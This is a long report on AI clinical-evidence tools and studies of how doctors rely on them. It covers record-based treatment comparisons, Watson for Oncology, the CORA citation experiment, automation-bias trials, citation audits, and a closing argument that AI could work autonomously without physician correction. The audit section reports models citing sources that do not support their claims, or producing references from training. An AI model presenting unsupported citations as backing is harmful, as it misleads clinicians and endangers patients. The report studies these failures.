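If severity is the only relevant difference between the groups, A prevents 3.5 deaths per 100 patients. Propensity scores give the same answer. A mild case has a 0.2 probability of getting A and a severe case 0.8. Dividing the deaths on A by those probabilities gives 4 ÷ 0.2 + 80 ÷ 0.8 = 120 deaths per 1,000, or 12 per cent again.

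Now suppose the doctors judged severity from how the patients looked and how they got up from a chair, but nobody recorded it. The tool then has only the bottom row of the table. It can match on age, sex and a hundred diagnosis codes, but unless some of these correlate with severity, A will still look worse.

Adding patients would make the estimate more precise, but it would still point in the wrong direction. With 500 people on each drug, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the apparent excess of deaths on A runs from about 2.8 to 11.2 percentage points. With 50,000 on each, it narrows to between 6.6 and 7.4.

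Partial records can also mislead, and this is probably the most common situation. Suppose the record labels severity correctly for 80 per cent of patients and wrongly for the rest, regardless of drug or outcome. The same calculation now gives 15.5 per cent deaths on A and 11.3 per cent on B. The tool's output can accurately state that it adjusted for severity and still recommend the worse drug. If doctors followed that advice and moved all 400 severe cases from A to B, about 100 of them would die instead of 80.

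Callahan and colleagues tested their methods in both situations. They created eight artificial datasets of 10,000 patients each. In the two where a recorded characteristic affected both the choice of treatment and survival, propensity matching recovered the true effect. They then used Stanford's real records to examine pairs of drugs and outcomes that experts consider unrelated. The analysis wrongly found an effect for 27 of 137 pairs in one reference list (20 per cent) and 7 of 42 in another (17 per cent). At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance alone should produce false effects in about 5 per cent of pairs. Some of the excess may come from coding errors or mistakes in the reference lists, but unrecorded differences between patients are an obvious possible cause.

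The team also repeated analyses in a second database and got matching conclusions for 68 to 74 per cent of outcomes. Callahan and colleagues point out that randomised trials agree with one another at a similar rate. But agreement between databases is weak evidence against confounding by indication. If doctors across the country give drug A to sicker patients, drug A will look worse in every database.

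### Atropos Health

The Stanford study ended in August 2019, and the team founded Atropos Health to offer the service nationally, according to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*. The company licenses the technology from the university and charges hospitals for the service, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments* (2021).

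According to Atropos Health, its newer product, the Evidence Agent, differs from the consultation because it reads the patient's record and offers evidence on treatment options without waiting for a question. Fierce Healthcare's *Atropos Health launches agentic AI for clinical evidence at Stanford Health Care* (2025) reports that Stanford Health Care has deployed the agent, which works with ChatEHR, the hospital's AI tool for querying patient records. *The Atropos Evidence Agent Will Deliver AI powered Evidence within Physician Workflow* announces connections to Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which records and transcribes visits, and to Teams, where clinicians can use the agent in meetings about a patient.

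Many of the answers draw on a library called Alexandria. HIT Consultant (2026) describes its contents as research-style summaries derived from linked health records and insurance claims. Atropos Health's *Atropos Evidence™ Agent* puts their number at 10 million and advertises an 88 per cent success rate in answering questions with evidence when the library is combined with other material. That rate measures how often the doctor gets an answer, not how often the answer is right. Even a small error rate matters at this scale. Ten million comparisons between treatments that did not differ would produce about half a million false findings by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

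Stanford physician Andrew Schechtman writes in *Patient-matched evidence, delivered where decisions happen* that the agent seems to read his mind and raises questions he might not have thought to ask. This is an advantage over the old service, which depended on a doctor noticing a gap and sending an email. Schechtman also says he can look at a quick summary and decide whether to read the whole article. In the old service, an expert discussed the limits of every result with the doctor. The agent saves days and most of the $550, but the doctor now has to notice those limits herself.

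### Epic's Cosmos

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, pools de-identified data from its customers in a database named Cosmos. Epic's *Cosmos* puts the database at 310 million patients from 2,334 hospitals and nearly 52,000 clinics. Two tools let doctors use this data while treating a patient. Best Care Choices for My Patient shows how similar patients responded to the treatments a doctor is considering. Look-Alikes, which is for rare conditions and medical mysteries, puts the doctor in touch with other clinicians who may have treated a similar case. Look-Alikes implies less about which treatment works, because it is more like an introduction to a colleague.

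In October 2022 Epic planned to pilot the treatment tool for high blood pressure, according to *'Best Care' Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022). Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, said in WisBusiness' *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer* that a doctor would look at what happened to patients "just like you" over three or five years, see which drug was associated with the fewest strokes and heart attacks, and perhaps choose that one.

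By August 2026, nearly 60 organisations were using Epic's Best Care Choices tool, and clinicians had used the company's Look-Alikes tool 25,000 times in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). OpenEvidence receives that many questions in under an hour. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports that some early users found the most common drug was not the best one for a certain type of patient. That could be a valuable discovery or the result of confounding by indication, and the reader would need to know how the tool adjusts for the reasons behind each prescription. Neither Epic's product description nor chief executive Judy Faulkner's remarks when she presented the tools at Epic's annual meeting explain this.

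Epic's guidance for researchers is more cautious than its marketing. Epic's *Cosmos Publication Checklist* (2026) warns that patient counts tend to rise over time because more organisations have joined, so an apparent increase in a treatment may only reflect a bigger database. It also tells researchers to draw conclusions from the full dataset, since a random sample can look different, especially for small groups. The Epic Research study *Once daily antihypertensive dosing associated with better blood pressure control* notes that its data show prescribing patterns and do not confirm that patients took the drugs. Two teams, each with a clinician and a scientist, carried out that study independently and compared conclusions, a check that is not available to a doctor who opens a treatment pattern between appointments.

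Epic is also developing Curiosity, a model that is trained on Cosmos and predicts what will happen to a patient. It plans to release Curiosity inside its record software in March 2027. Yale researchers tested the model on 3,000 patients who had left the emergency department after treatment for abdominal pain, Fierce Healthcare reports. In a preprint, they found that it predicted hospital admissions after a return visit better than a conventional model did. Such predictions could be useful, but predicting outcomes is different from comparing treatments. A model may correctly predict that patients on drug A will die more often, because A's patients are sicker, without helping a clinician choose between A and B.

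There is little evidence that any of these tools improves care. The best evaluation is still Stanford's study of 100 requests, which had no control group, relied on volunteers and measured what doctors said they would do. Callahan and colleagues called for studies at several hospitals to measure patients' outcomes and the cost of care. *An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions* demonstrates a similar service on a single example but does not test its effect on doctors' decisions. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026) argues that doctors need published evidence and the experience of similar patients in one workflow. This is plausible, but Truveta has an interest in saying so because it supplies the data on similar patients.

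### When common practice becomes the evidence

A treatment pattern shows what doctors did. They may have chosen a drug because it worked, or because their teachers used it, the hospital stocked it, the insurer paid for it or a sales representative had recently promoted it. Adjusting for differences between patients doesn't remove these influences from a display of the most common treatment.

Such a display can also strengthen the habit it shows. Imagine two equally good drugs and 1,000 new patients a year, of whom 600 get drug B and 400 get drug A. A tool starts to show doctors that most similar patients receive B. Each year, the number of patients given A falls by a fifth because some doctors follow the majority and prescribe B instead. After five years, only 131 patients a year get A, and B's share has risen from 60 to 87 per cent. A doctor who opens the tool then sees a much larger majority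 for B, although nobody has learned anything new about either drug. The yearly results for A are also less precise, with a margin of error about three-quarters wider. A new drug would be at an even greater disadvantage because no past patients would have received it.

Showing outcomes as well as frequencies should weaken this loop, provided that the adjustment is sound. But a successful treatment can erase the pattern that justified it. If Stanford's doctors had started giving anticoagulants to every child with lupus and pancreatitis, and the drugs had worked, a search ten years later would have found few clots in these children. A hurried reader might then have concluded that such children don't need the drugs.

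### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology is an older example of one group's practice presented as general advice. IBM developed it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and hospitals in several countries used it in the 2010s to recommend cancer treatments. In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported for STAT on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, the specialists had trained the system largely on made-up patients and on the treatments they themselves would choose. Its recommendations therefore reflected the preferences of a few doctors at one hospital and drew little on how real patients had fared.

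In one case from the documents, the system recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, even though the drug carries a warning about severe bleeding. The cancer centre replied that it believed the case came from a test of the system and did not involve a real patient. A doctor would still have to catch an error like this, and a famous hospital's name on the product may have made doctors less inclined to look for one.

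IBM and its customers often judged the system by how often it agreed with doctors. In a 2018 paper in *Annals of Oncology*, Somashekhar and colleagues compared its advice with the decisions of a panel of cancer specialists in Bengaluru, India, for 638 breast cancers. They reported 93 per cent agreement, counting a case as agreement if the panel's choice was among the options the system recommended or merely listed for consideration. In 2017, Ross and Swetlitz reported that a hospital in Denmark had dropped the system after its doctors agreed with it only about a third of the time.

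These two figures cover different cancers and methods, so they are only roughly comparable. But a gap that wide suggests that agreement partly measures how closely local doctors already follow New York practice. The agreement rate cannot show who was right when the doctors and the system disagreed, or whether they shared a mistake when they agreed. A system that always agreed with the doctor would score 100 per cent without improving any decision. IBM would have needed to know what happened to the patients to find out whether the advice was any good.

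### Before acting on a pattern

Suppose the hypothetical patient's doctor opens a record tool and sees that patients in the insurance cohort had less major bleeding on apixaban than on warfarin. She should ask who these patients were and whether her own patient would have been included. The tool may have identified kidney disease from billing codes instead of laboratory results.

She should also look for the option the display leaves out, which here is no anticoagulant. A record tool could add an untreated group, but doctors often withhold anticoagulants from the frailest patients, so that comparison would be even more prone to confounding by indication.

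Then she needs to ask why those patients got one drug rather than the other. She is better placed to answer this than most statisticians, because she makes such choices herself. She can list her reasons for choosing warfarin, such as the price of apixaban or a patient's probable need for dialysis soon, and ask whether the database records each one and whether the tool adjusted for it. If something important is missing, she should consider which drug the omission would favour. Here the sicker patients may have received warfarin, which would exaggerate apixaban's advantage.

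The number of bleeds matters as well as the number of patients, because a large group with few bleeds can still give an imprecise estimate. A tool should show how many patients remained after matching, since the discarded patients may have been the most like the clinician's own. It should also show how it determines whether patients took the drug, and whether its data would include a bleed treated at another hospital. If only 40 comparable patients remain, that is a reason to rely less on the pattern, even if the database contains millions of people.

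At Stanford, a clinician trained in informatics raised most of these points before the doctor saw a result. When a tool shows results automatically, the doctor has to raise them herself. If she cannot get the answers, she can still use the pattern as a reason to call a nephrologist, but she should not change the prescription based on it. She may also feel pressure to follow the pattern, because when a screen shows that most doctors chose apixaban, any other choice looks like a departure from common practice, which could count against her in court. The best protection against that pressure is a note, written the same day, recording what the database could not have included about this patient.

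## How citations affect doctors' response to wrong advice

Literature tools cite their sources so that doctors can check an answer before acting on it, but this protects patients only if the check catches wrong answers. In an August 2026 preprint, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues examined how 46 physicians responded to right and wrong answers that came with citations. On average, the physicians did better after seeing the tool's answers. But when they thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they usually gave up their own right one.

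### The CORA experiment

The group, led from the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, built CORA, a retrieval tool for dermatology. For this experiment, it searched 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. One language model planned the search and checked whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. If they weren't, it rewrote the query and searched again, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, received the ten best passages, chose an answer and listed the passages it had used.

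The physicians came from 21 countries, and all assessed skin conditions in their clinical work. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each, the physician first picked an answer alone. The screen then showed CORA's choice with the passages it cited, at most five, and the physician marked each passage as supporting that choice or not. The instructions were to judge this separately from whether CORA's answer seemed correct. Finally, the physician kept or changed the original answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and the physicians got no feedback while answering.

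The 46 physicians made 736 decisions in total.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians got 521 of 736 decisions right on their own (70.8 per cent) and 608 right after seeing CORA's answer (82.6 per cent), a rise of 11.8 percentage points. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 87. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed level and one did worse.

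### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Average accuracy can rise even if doctors get worse at resisting bad advice, as long as most of the advice is good. Chanda's team therefore used two measures of appropriate reliance from Schemmer and colleagues. Each counts only the decisions in which following or ignoring the advice could change the result.

Relative AI reliance concerns the cases where the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share of these in which the doctor switched to CORA's answer:

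110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance concerns the cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share of these in which the doctor kept the original answer:

31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

Ideally, both measures would be 100 per cent. A doctor who always copied CORA would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians scored between these extremes, so they were weighing the advice to some extent. Chanda and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, which would lead doctors to defer to CORA completely.

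Either the physician's initial answer or CORA's was right in 692 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always knew which to believe would have scored 94 per cent. The physicians fell short of that by 84 decisions. In 61 of these they rejected correct advice, and in 17 they gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong. In the other six they gave up a correct answer that CORA had also chosen, perhaps by a slip or after misreading a passage. CORA was right 644 times (87.5 per cent), so a physician who always copied it would have scored higher than the group did.

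By this count, physicians made more errors by trusting the tool too little (61) than by trusting it too much (17). Either kind of error would leave a real patient with the wrong diagnosis or treatment. They differ in responsibility, because in the 61 cases the physician would also have been wrong without the tool, whereas in the 17 the physician had the right answer before the tool gave a wrong one.

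### When a citation seemed to support the answer

The researchers then separated the decisions by whether the physician had marked at least one passage as supporting CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

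When a passage seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians adopted right advice much more often and resisted wrong advice much less often. In these cases, they switched to CORA's answer 76.9 per cent of the time when it was right, and abandoned a right answer of their own in 15 of 23 cases (65.2 per cent) when it was wrong. With only 23 cases in one group, chance could easily explain a gap of that size. There is therefore little sign that physicians could still tell good advice from bad once they thought they had found support.

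Physicians had good reason to switch to CORA's answer when a passage seemed to support it. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. When at least two of them found a supportive passage, CORA's answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent when they did not. In the 144 disagreements between a physician and CORA where one was right and a passage looked supportive, CORA was right 121 times.

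But going by the percentages, CORA got 24 of those 192 questions wrong, and most raters had found a supportive passage for 11 of the 24. A doctor who relied on this check alone would miss nearly half of the tool's errors.

Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct. They suggest that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable. They also write that no source could have supported CORA's wrong answers, which goes too far. An old textbook can support an answer that later trials have overturned, and examination answer keys contain mistakes too. In those cases a doctor could read the passage correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

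### Limits of the CORA study

The most worrying result is based on 23 decisions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for how often doctors resisted wrong advice runs from 17.2 to 52.6 per cent when the advice came with a passage that seemed to support it, and from 79.2 to 100 per cent when it did not. These intervals are far apart, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The result is also only an association. The researchers did not control which answers got convincing passages, and they relied on ratings that physicians gave after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own choice may have been readier both to see support in the passages and to change her mind, in which case the doubt would explain much of the pattern. Some evidence suggests that citations can affect trust directly. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations increased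 people's stated trust in AI answers even when the citations were random. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a paper on AI search tools, notes that more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not the sources support it. But the experiment with random citations measured how much non-experts said they trusted the answers, not whether citations changed what doctors prescribed.

The study also had no separate control group. Every physician answered alone and then with CORA, so some of the 11.8-point improvement may have come from reconsidering the question. Physicians given the same guidelines and an ordinary search box, or CORA's answers without citations, might also have improved.

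The questions came from collections of exam-style questions, and the researchers used only the 45.5 per cent for which CORA had rated its own search as sufficient. That excludes questions on which the library had little useful material, where a tool might be more likely to cite something that is merely on topic. The researchers withheld the names of the sources, so a physician could not discount a passage for being old. They highlighted the relevant sentences, which would make a real source quicker to read. They expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes for each question and its passages.

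The researchers chose Llama-4 Scout, an older model, because a clinic can run an open model on its own computers and keep the version fixed. CORA scored 93.0 per cent on the larger question set when GPT-5 wrote the answers. A better model would give doctors fewer wrong answers to catch, but the study can't show whether doctors would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

These were also physicians answering questions in their own field, whereas OpenEvidence's users often ask about someone else's.

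### Errors inserted on purpose

Chanda's group could study only the mistakes CORA happened to make, which may have been mostly on questions that were hard for everyone. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) inserted the mistakes themselves and randomly chose which doctors would see them.

The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references or both. Half could consult the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

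Three other physicians marked the work without knowing who had seen which version. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent with the original advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the original advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice.

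These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the flawed advice did harm only in the other three, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones, so the training may have helped, but it clearly did not stop the flawed advice from doing harm.

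The trial's AI advice was wrong in half the cases, a much higher rate than CORA's one in eight, and doctors who met that many errors in practice might soon stop asking the AI. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, though, because doctors would have less reason to expect them. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up with 72 physicians, tested a way to change how doctors review AI advice. A warning about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer raised scores by 7.6 points.

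In the Pakistani trial, Qazi's group showed that wrong advice causes wrong diagnoses, but Chanda and colleagues point out that the recommendations came without citations. Chanda's group showed that doctors defer to the advice more often when a citation looks supportive. Neither group tested whether the citation causes them to defer. Chanda and colleagues describe the experiment that would test this, in which researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages, and then compare what doctors do.

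### Explanations for a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports an older experiment that did randomise whether clinicians saw the basis of the advice. The AI models predicted diagnoses but did not write prose or cite papers. The researchers tested whether explaining each prediction would help clinicians notice that a model was biased.

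Researchers surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone, The Hospitalist reports. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the nine descriptions had no AI prediction and served as the baseline, according to HealthDay (2023).

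In Jabbour's study, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. With a systematically biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not offset the drop. Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that researchers still had a lot to do to explain a model's decisions to clinicians in terms they can understand. Citations may work better than those explanations, because a paragraph from a guideline is much easier for a doctor to read than an account of how a statistical model works, but the study's results are a reason not to assume so.

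Long experience gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

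### Whether the sources support the answers

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how often a tool's citations fail to support what it writes. For CORA, the physicians judged that 60.6 per cent of the individual passages supported the answer. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system called SourceCheckup to run the best-known audit of this kind, which covers general-purpose models.

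*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the preprint of the SourceCheckup study, describes how the tool generates a question from a medical reference text, puts it to a language model and splits the response into separate statements. Another model then checks each statement against each source for supporting evidence. An early version covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*. The automated checker agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This result makes the checker a reasonable substitute for a human rater, but it also shows that doctors often disagree about whether a source supports a statement.

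Wu and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher because one unsupported statement makes the whole response fail. If each statement in a ten-statement answer had an independent 95 per cent chance of being supported, the whole answer would pass only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A doctor usually acts on one or two statements, so the rate per statement matters more to her, as long as she checks the statements she intends to act on.

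Some of these citations may not come from a search. In Kim and colleagues' expert evaluation of retrieval systems, about 90 per cent of GPT-4o's references came from the passages the search had found. For Llama-3.1, the other model they tested, the figure was 62 per cent, and the model produced the rest from what it had learned in training. A doctor might not be able to tell the two kinds apart on screen.

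All of these models are now old, and none of the figures describes OpenEvidence, whose citations were always real and relevant in Hambrick and colleagues' small test. A more recent paper, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026), proposes building the audit into the tool. Retrieval-based answers can still contain false statements, so the tool would check each claim in a long answer against the retrieved text and correct it where necessary. This should reduce the number of misread studies, but it would help less when a claim matches a source that is out of date or describes different patients.

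### What a citation lets a clinician check

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. The paper argues that citations, as usually displayed, often show only that the source exists.

For the invented patient with atrial fibrillation, the doctor can answer the first question with one click, because ARISTOTLE is a real trial. To answer the second, the doctor has to find the sentence or table behind the claim that apixaban led to fewer strokes and less bleeding than warfarin. A tool can save the doctor time by linking each claim to the exact passage. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes a urology chatbot that shows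 a preview of the source text beside each reference. With a similar preview, the doctor could confirm the claim about ARISTOTLE, which is true.

This doctor would go wrong on the third question. If the CORA researchers had shown her the ARISTOTLE passage and asked whether it supported apixaban over warfarin, she would probably have said yes, because the trial's limits on kidney function are in another part of the paper. A relevance rating such as EvidenceGrade's would at most prompt her to look for those limits.

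When a tool disagrees with a doctor's first judgement, she can check whether the cited passage rules out her own answer as well as whether it supports the tool's. A passage that fits the tool's answer may fit hers equally well. In CORA's multiple-choice format, a passage describing the right disease could be consistent with two of the options, but the physicians had to say only whether it supported one of them. No experiment has yet shown that this extra check improves decisions, but the suggestion follows from the error that Chanda and colleagues describe.

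A clinician cannot tell from a citation that the summary missed a study or that the weight in the patient's record is outdated. Some legal rules depend on whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, and a list of sources is an obvious way for a vendor to show that she can. But the CORA physicians had the sources, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still changed right answers to wrong ones.

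## Whether a doctor's review improves on the AI's answer

In the CORA experiment, physicians who reviewed an AI tool's answers were right less often than the tool alone. Most safeguards for medical AI are based on the assumption that a doctor and an AI tool together are safer than either alone. Hospitals and vendors keep a clinician in the process to catch the tool's errors, but the clinician can also reject good advice.

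Whether review raises accuracy depends on how often the tool is wrong (e), what share of its errors the doctor corrects (c), and what share of its right answers she replaces with wrong ones (s). The change in the proportion of right answers is:

e × c − (1 − e) × s

The CORA physicians gave the right final answer on 31 of the 92 questions the tool got wrong (33.7 per cent) and the wrong one on 67 of the 644 it got right (10.4 per cent). At those rates, review raises accuracy only if the tool is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time (10.4 ÷ (33.7 + 10.4)). The tool was wrong 12.5 per cent of the time, so the physicians' final answers were less accurate than its own. A more accurate tool leaves a doctor fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake, so a reviewer who improved on an older model's answers could make a newer one's worse.

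The formula gives every error the same weight, although some medical errors do more harm than others. If a doctor catches the one recommendation in fifty that would kill a patient, her review may be worthwhile even if she introduces several small mistakes in other recommendations.

### The GPT-4 trials

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references, such as UpToDate and Google, and had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were all based on real patients and had never been publicly released. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 three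 times themselves, using a prompt they had refined.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) describes a similar trial of management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. The 92 physicians received each case in stages and had to make choices with no single right answer, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance.

| | Diagnosis trial (median score) | Management trial (mean score) |
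|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Time per case without GPT-4 | 565 seconds | 690 seconds |
| Time per case with GPT-4 | 519 seconds | 802 seconds |

In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to physicians' scores (2 percentage points, 95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8), even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than physicians without it. In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, after statistical adjustment, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Scores in that trial were low, but Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* that the marking scheme lists every reasonable answer, so it has no pass mark.

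Part of the gain in management came from longer answers, and adjusting for length reduced it to 3.7 points. The graders also took no marks off for wrong answers. In a separate rating of possible harm, 7.7 per cent of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5 per cent of the others could have led to severe harm. GPT-4 seems to have helped doctors think of more good options without making them noticeably safer or more dangerous. Doctors using it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, whereas the diagnosis trial showed no clear difference in time.

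Nobody knows why the physicians in the first trial benefited so little from a model that did so well alone. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, adds that the two trials' results may differ because of their tasks, their scoring or the information they supplied. The GPT-4 scores come from only a handful of cases, and the model is now several generations old.

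### Harm by omission

Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in a much larger study, *First, do NOHARM* (a preprint, since expanded), and measured how often the models' advice could hurt someone. They started from 100 written consultations in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect the patients. They listed 4,249 plausible actions across the cases, and three physicians rated each action from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

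Twenty language models and four clinical retrieval tools gave advice containing a potentially severe error in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37 per cent of cases. The clinical tools did better as a group than the four best general models. Oermann's team found the opposite, which is another reason to treat the ranking of clinical tools and general models as unsettled.

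Omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. They are especially hard to catch in review because a doctor can see a dangerous drug listed in a plan but has to think of a missing blood test herself. A doctor who always works out her own plan would have a chance of noticing the omission, but one who only reads the tool's plan for mistakes probably would not.

In April 2026 the researchers gave some of these cases to 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The score combined precision (P), the share of a plan's actions that the experts approved, with recall (R), the share of the experts' recommended actions that the plan included:

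F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Both shares gave more weight to actions with more at stake. A severe harm counted 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate harm eight times as much.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Some never used the AI. The others averaged fewer than two messages per case, and the transcripts show that they left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their final plans. Adding everything GPT-5.4 suggested to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved, so the physicians must have included useful things that the model missed.

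That result is encouraging for collaboration, but the combined plan is hypothetical. A real doctor would have to decide which suggestions to keep, and a patient would have to attend all the tests. The scoring also favours thorough writing, because the AI program that marked the plans often counted an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues note that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors may not think of as part of the answer. A doctor who writes "start the drug, see in two weeks" may do more for the patient than her note suggests, so some of the gap between physicians and AI reflects what they wrote down.

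Other studies show the same ordering. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians in China plan treatment for difficult lung cancers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the physicians averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 when they could search a medical knowledge base and 66.3 with an AI tool that used the same knowledge base. About three-fifths of the improvement therefore came with access to the knowledge base alone. The tool's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. Several of the paper's authors work for the company that developed the tool, and the score measures how much of an expert checklist each plan covered, not how patients fared.

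In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent after reading AI recommendations, and few of their changes made a plan worse. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1 per cent of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5 per cent of specialist ones, which fits the pattern of doctors relying most on the tools when working outside their own field. Their adherence also rose most in specialist cases, doubling from 30.2 to 60.4 per cent.

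Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two meta-analyses from the same year, which pool the results of many studies. Clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the effect varied widely, and there was a substantial risk that journals had published mostly favourable results. There is therefore fair evidence, from written cases, that doctors diagnose better with AI than without it, but much less evidence that a doctor's review improves on the AI's answer.

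### The case for dropping routine review

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue that AI already equals or beats physicians at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. If so, they write, having humans correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some areas of care by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

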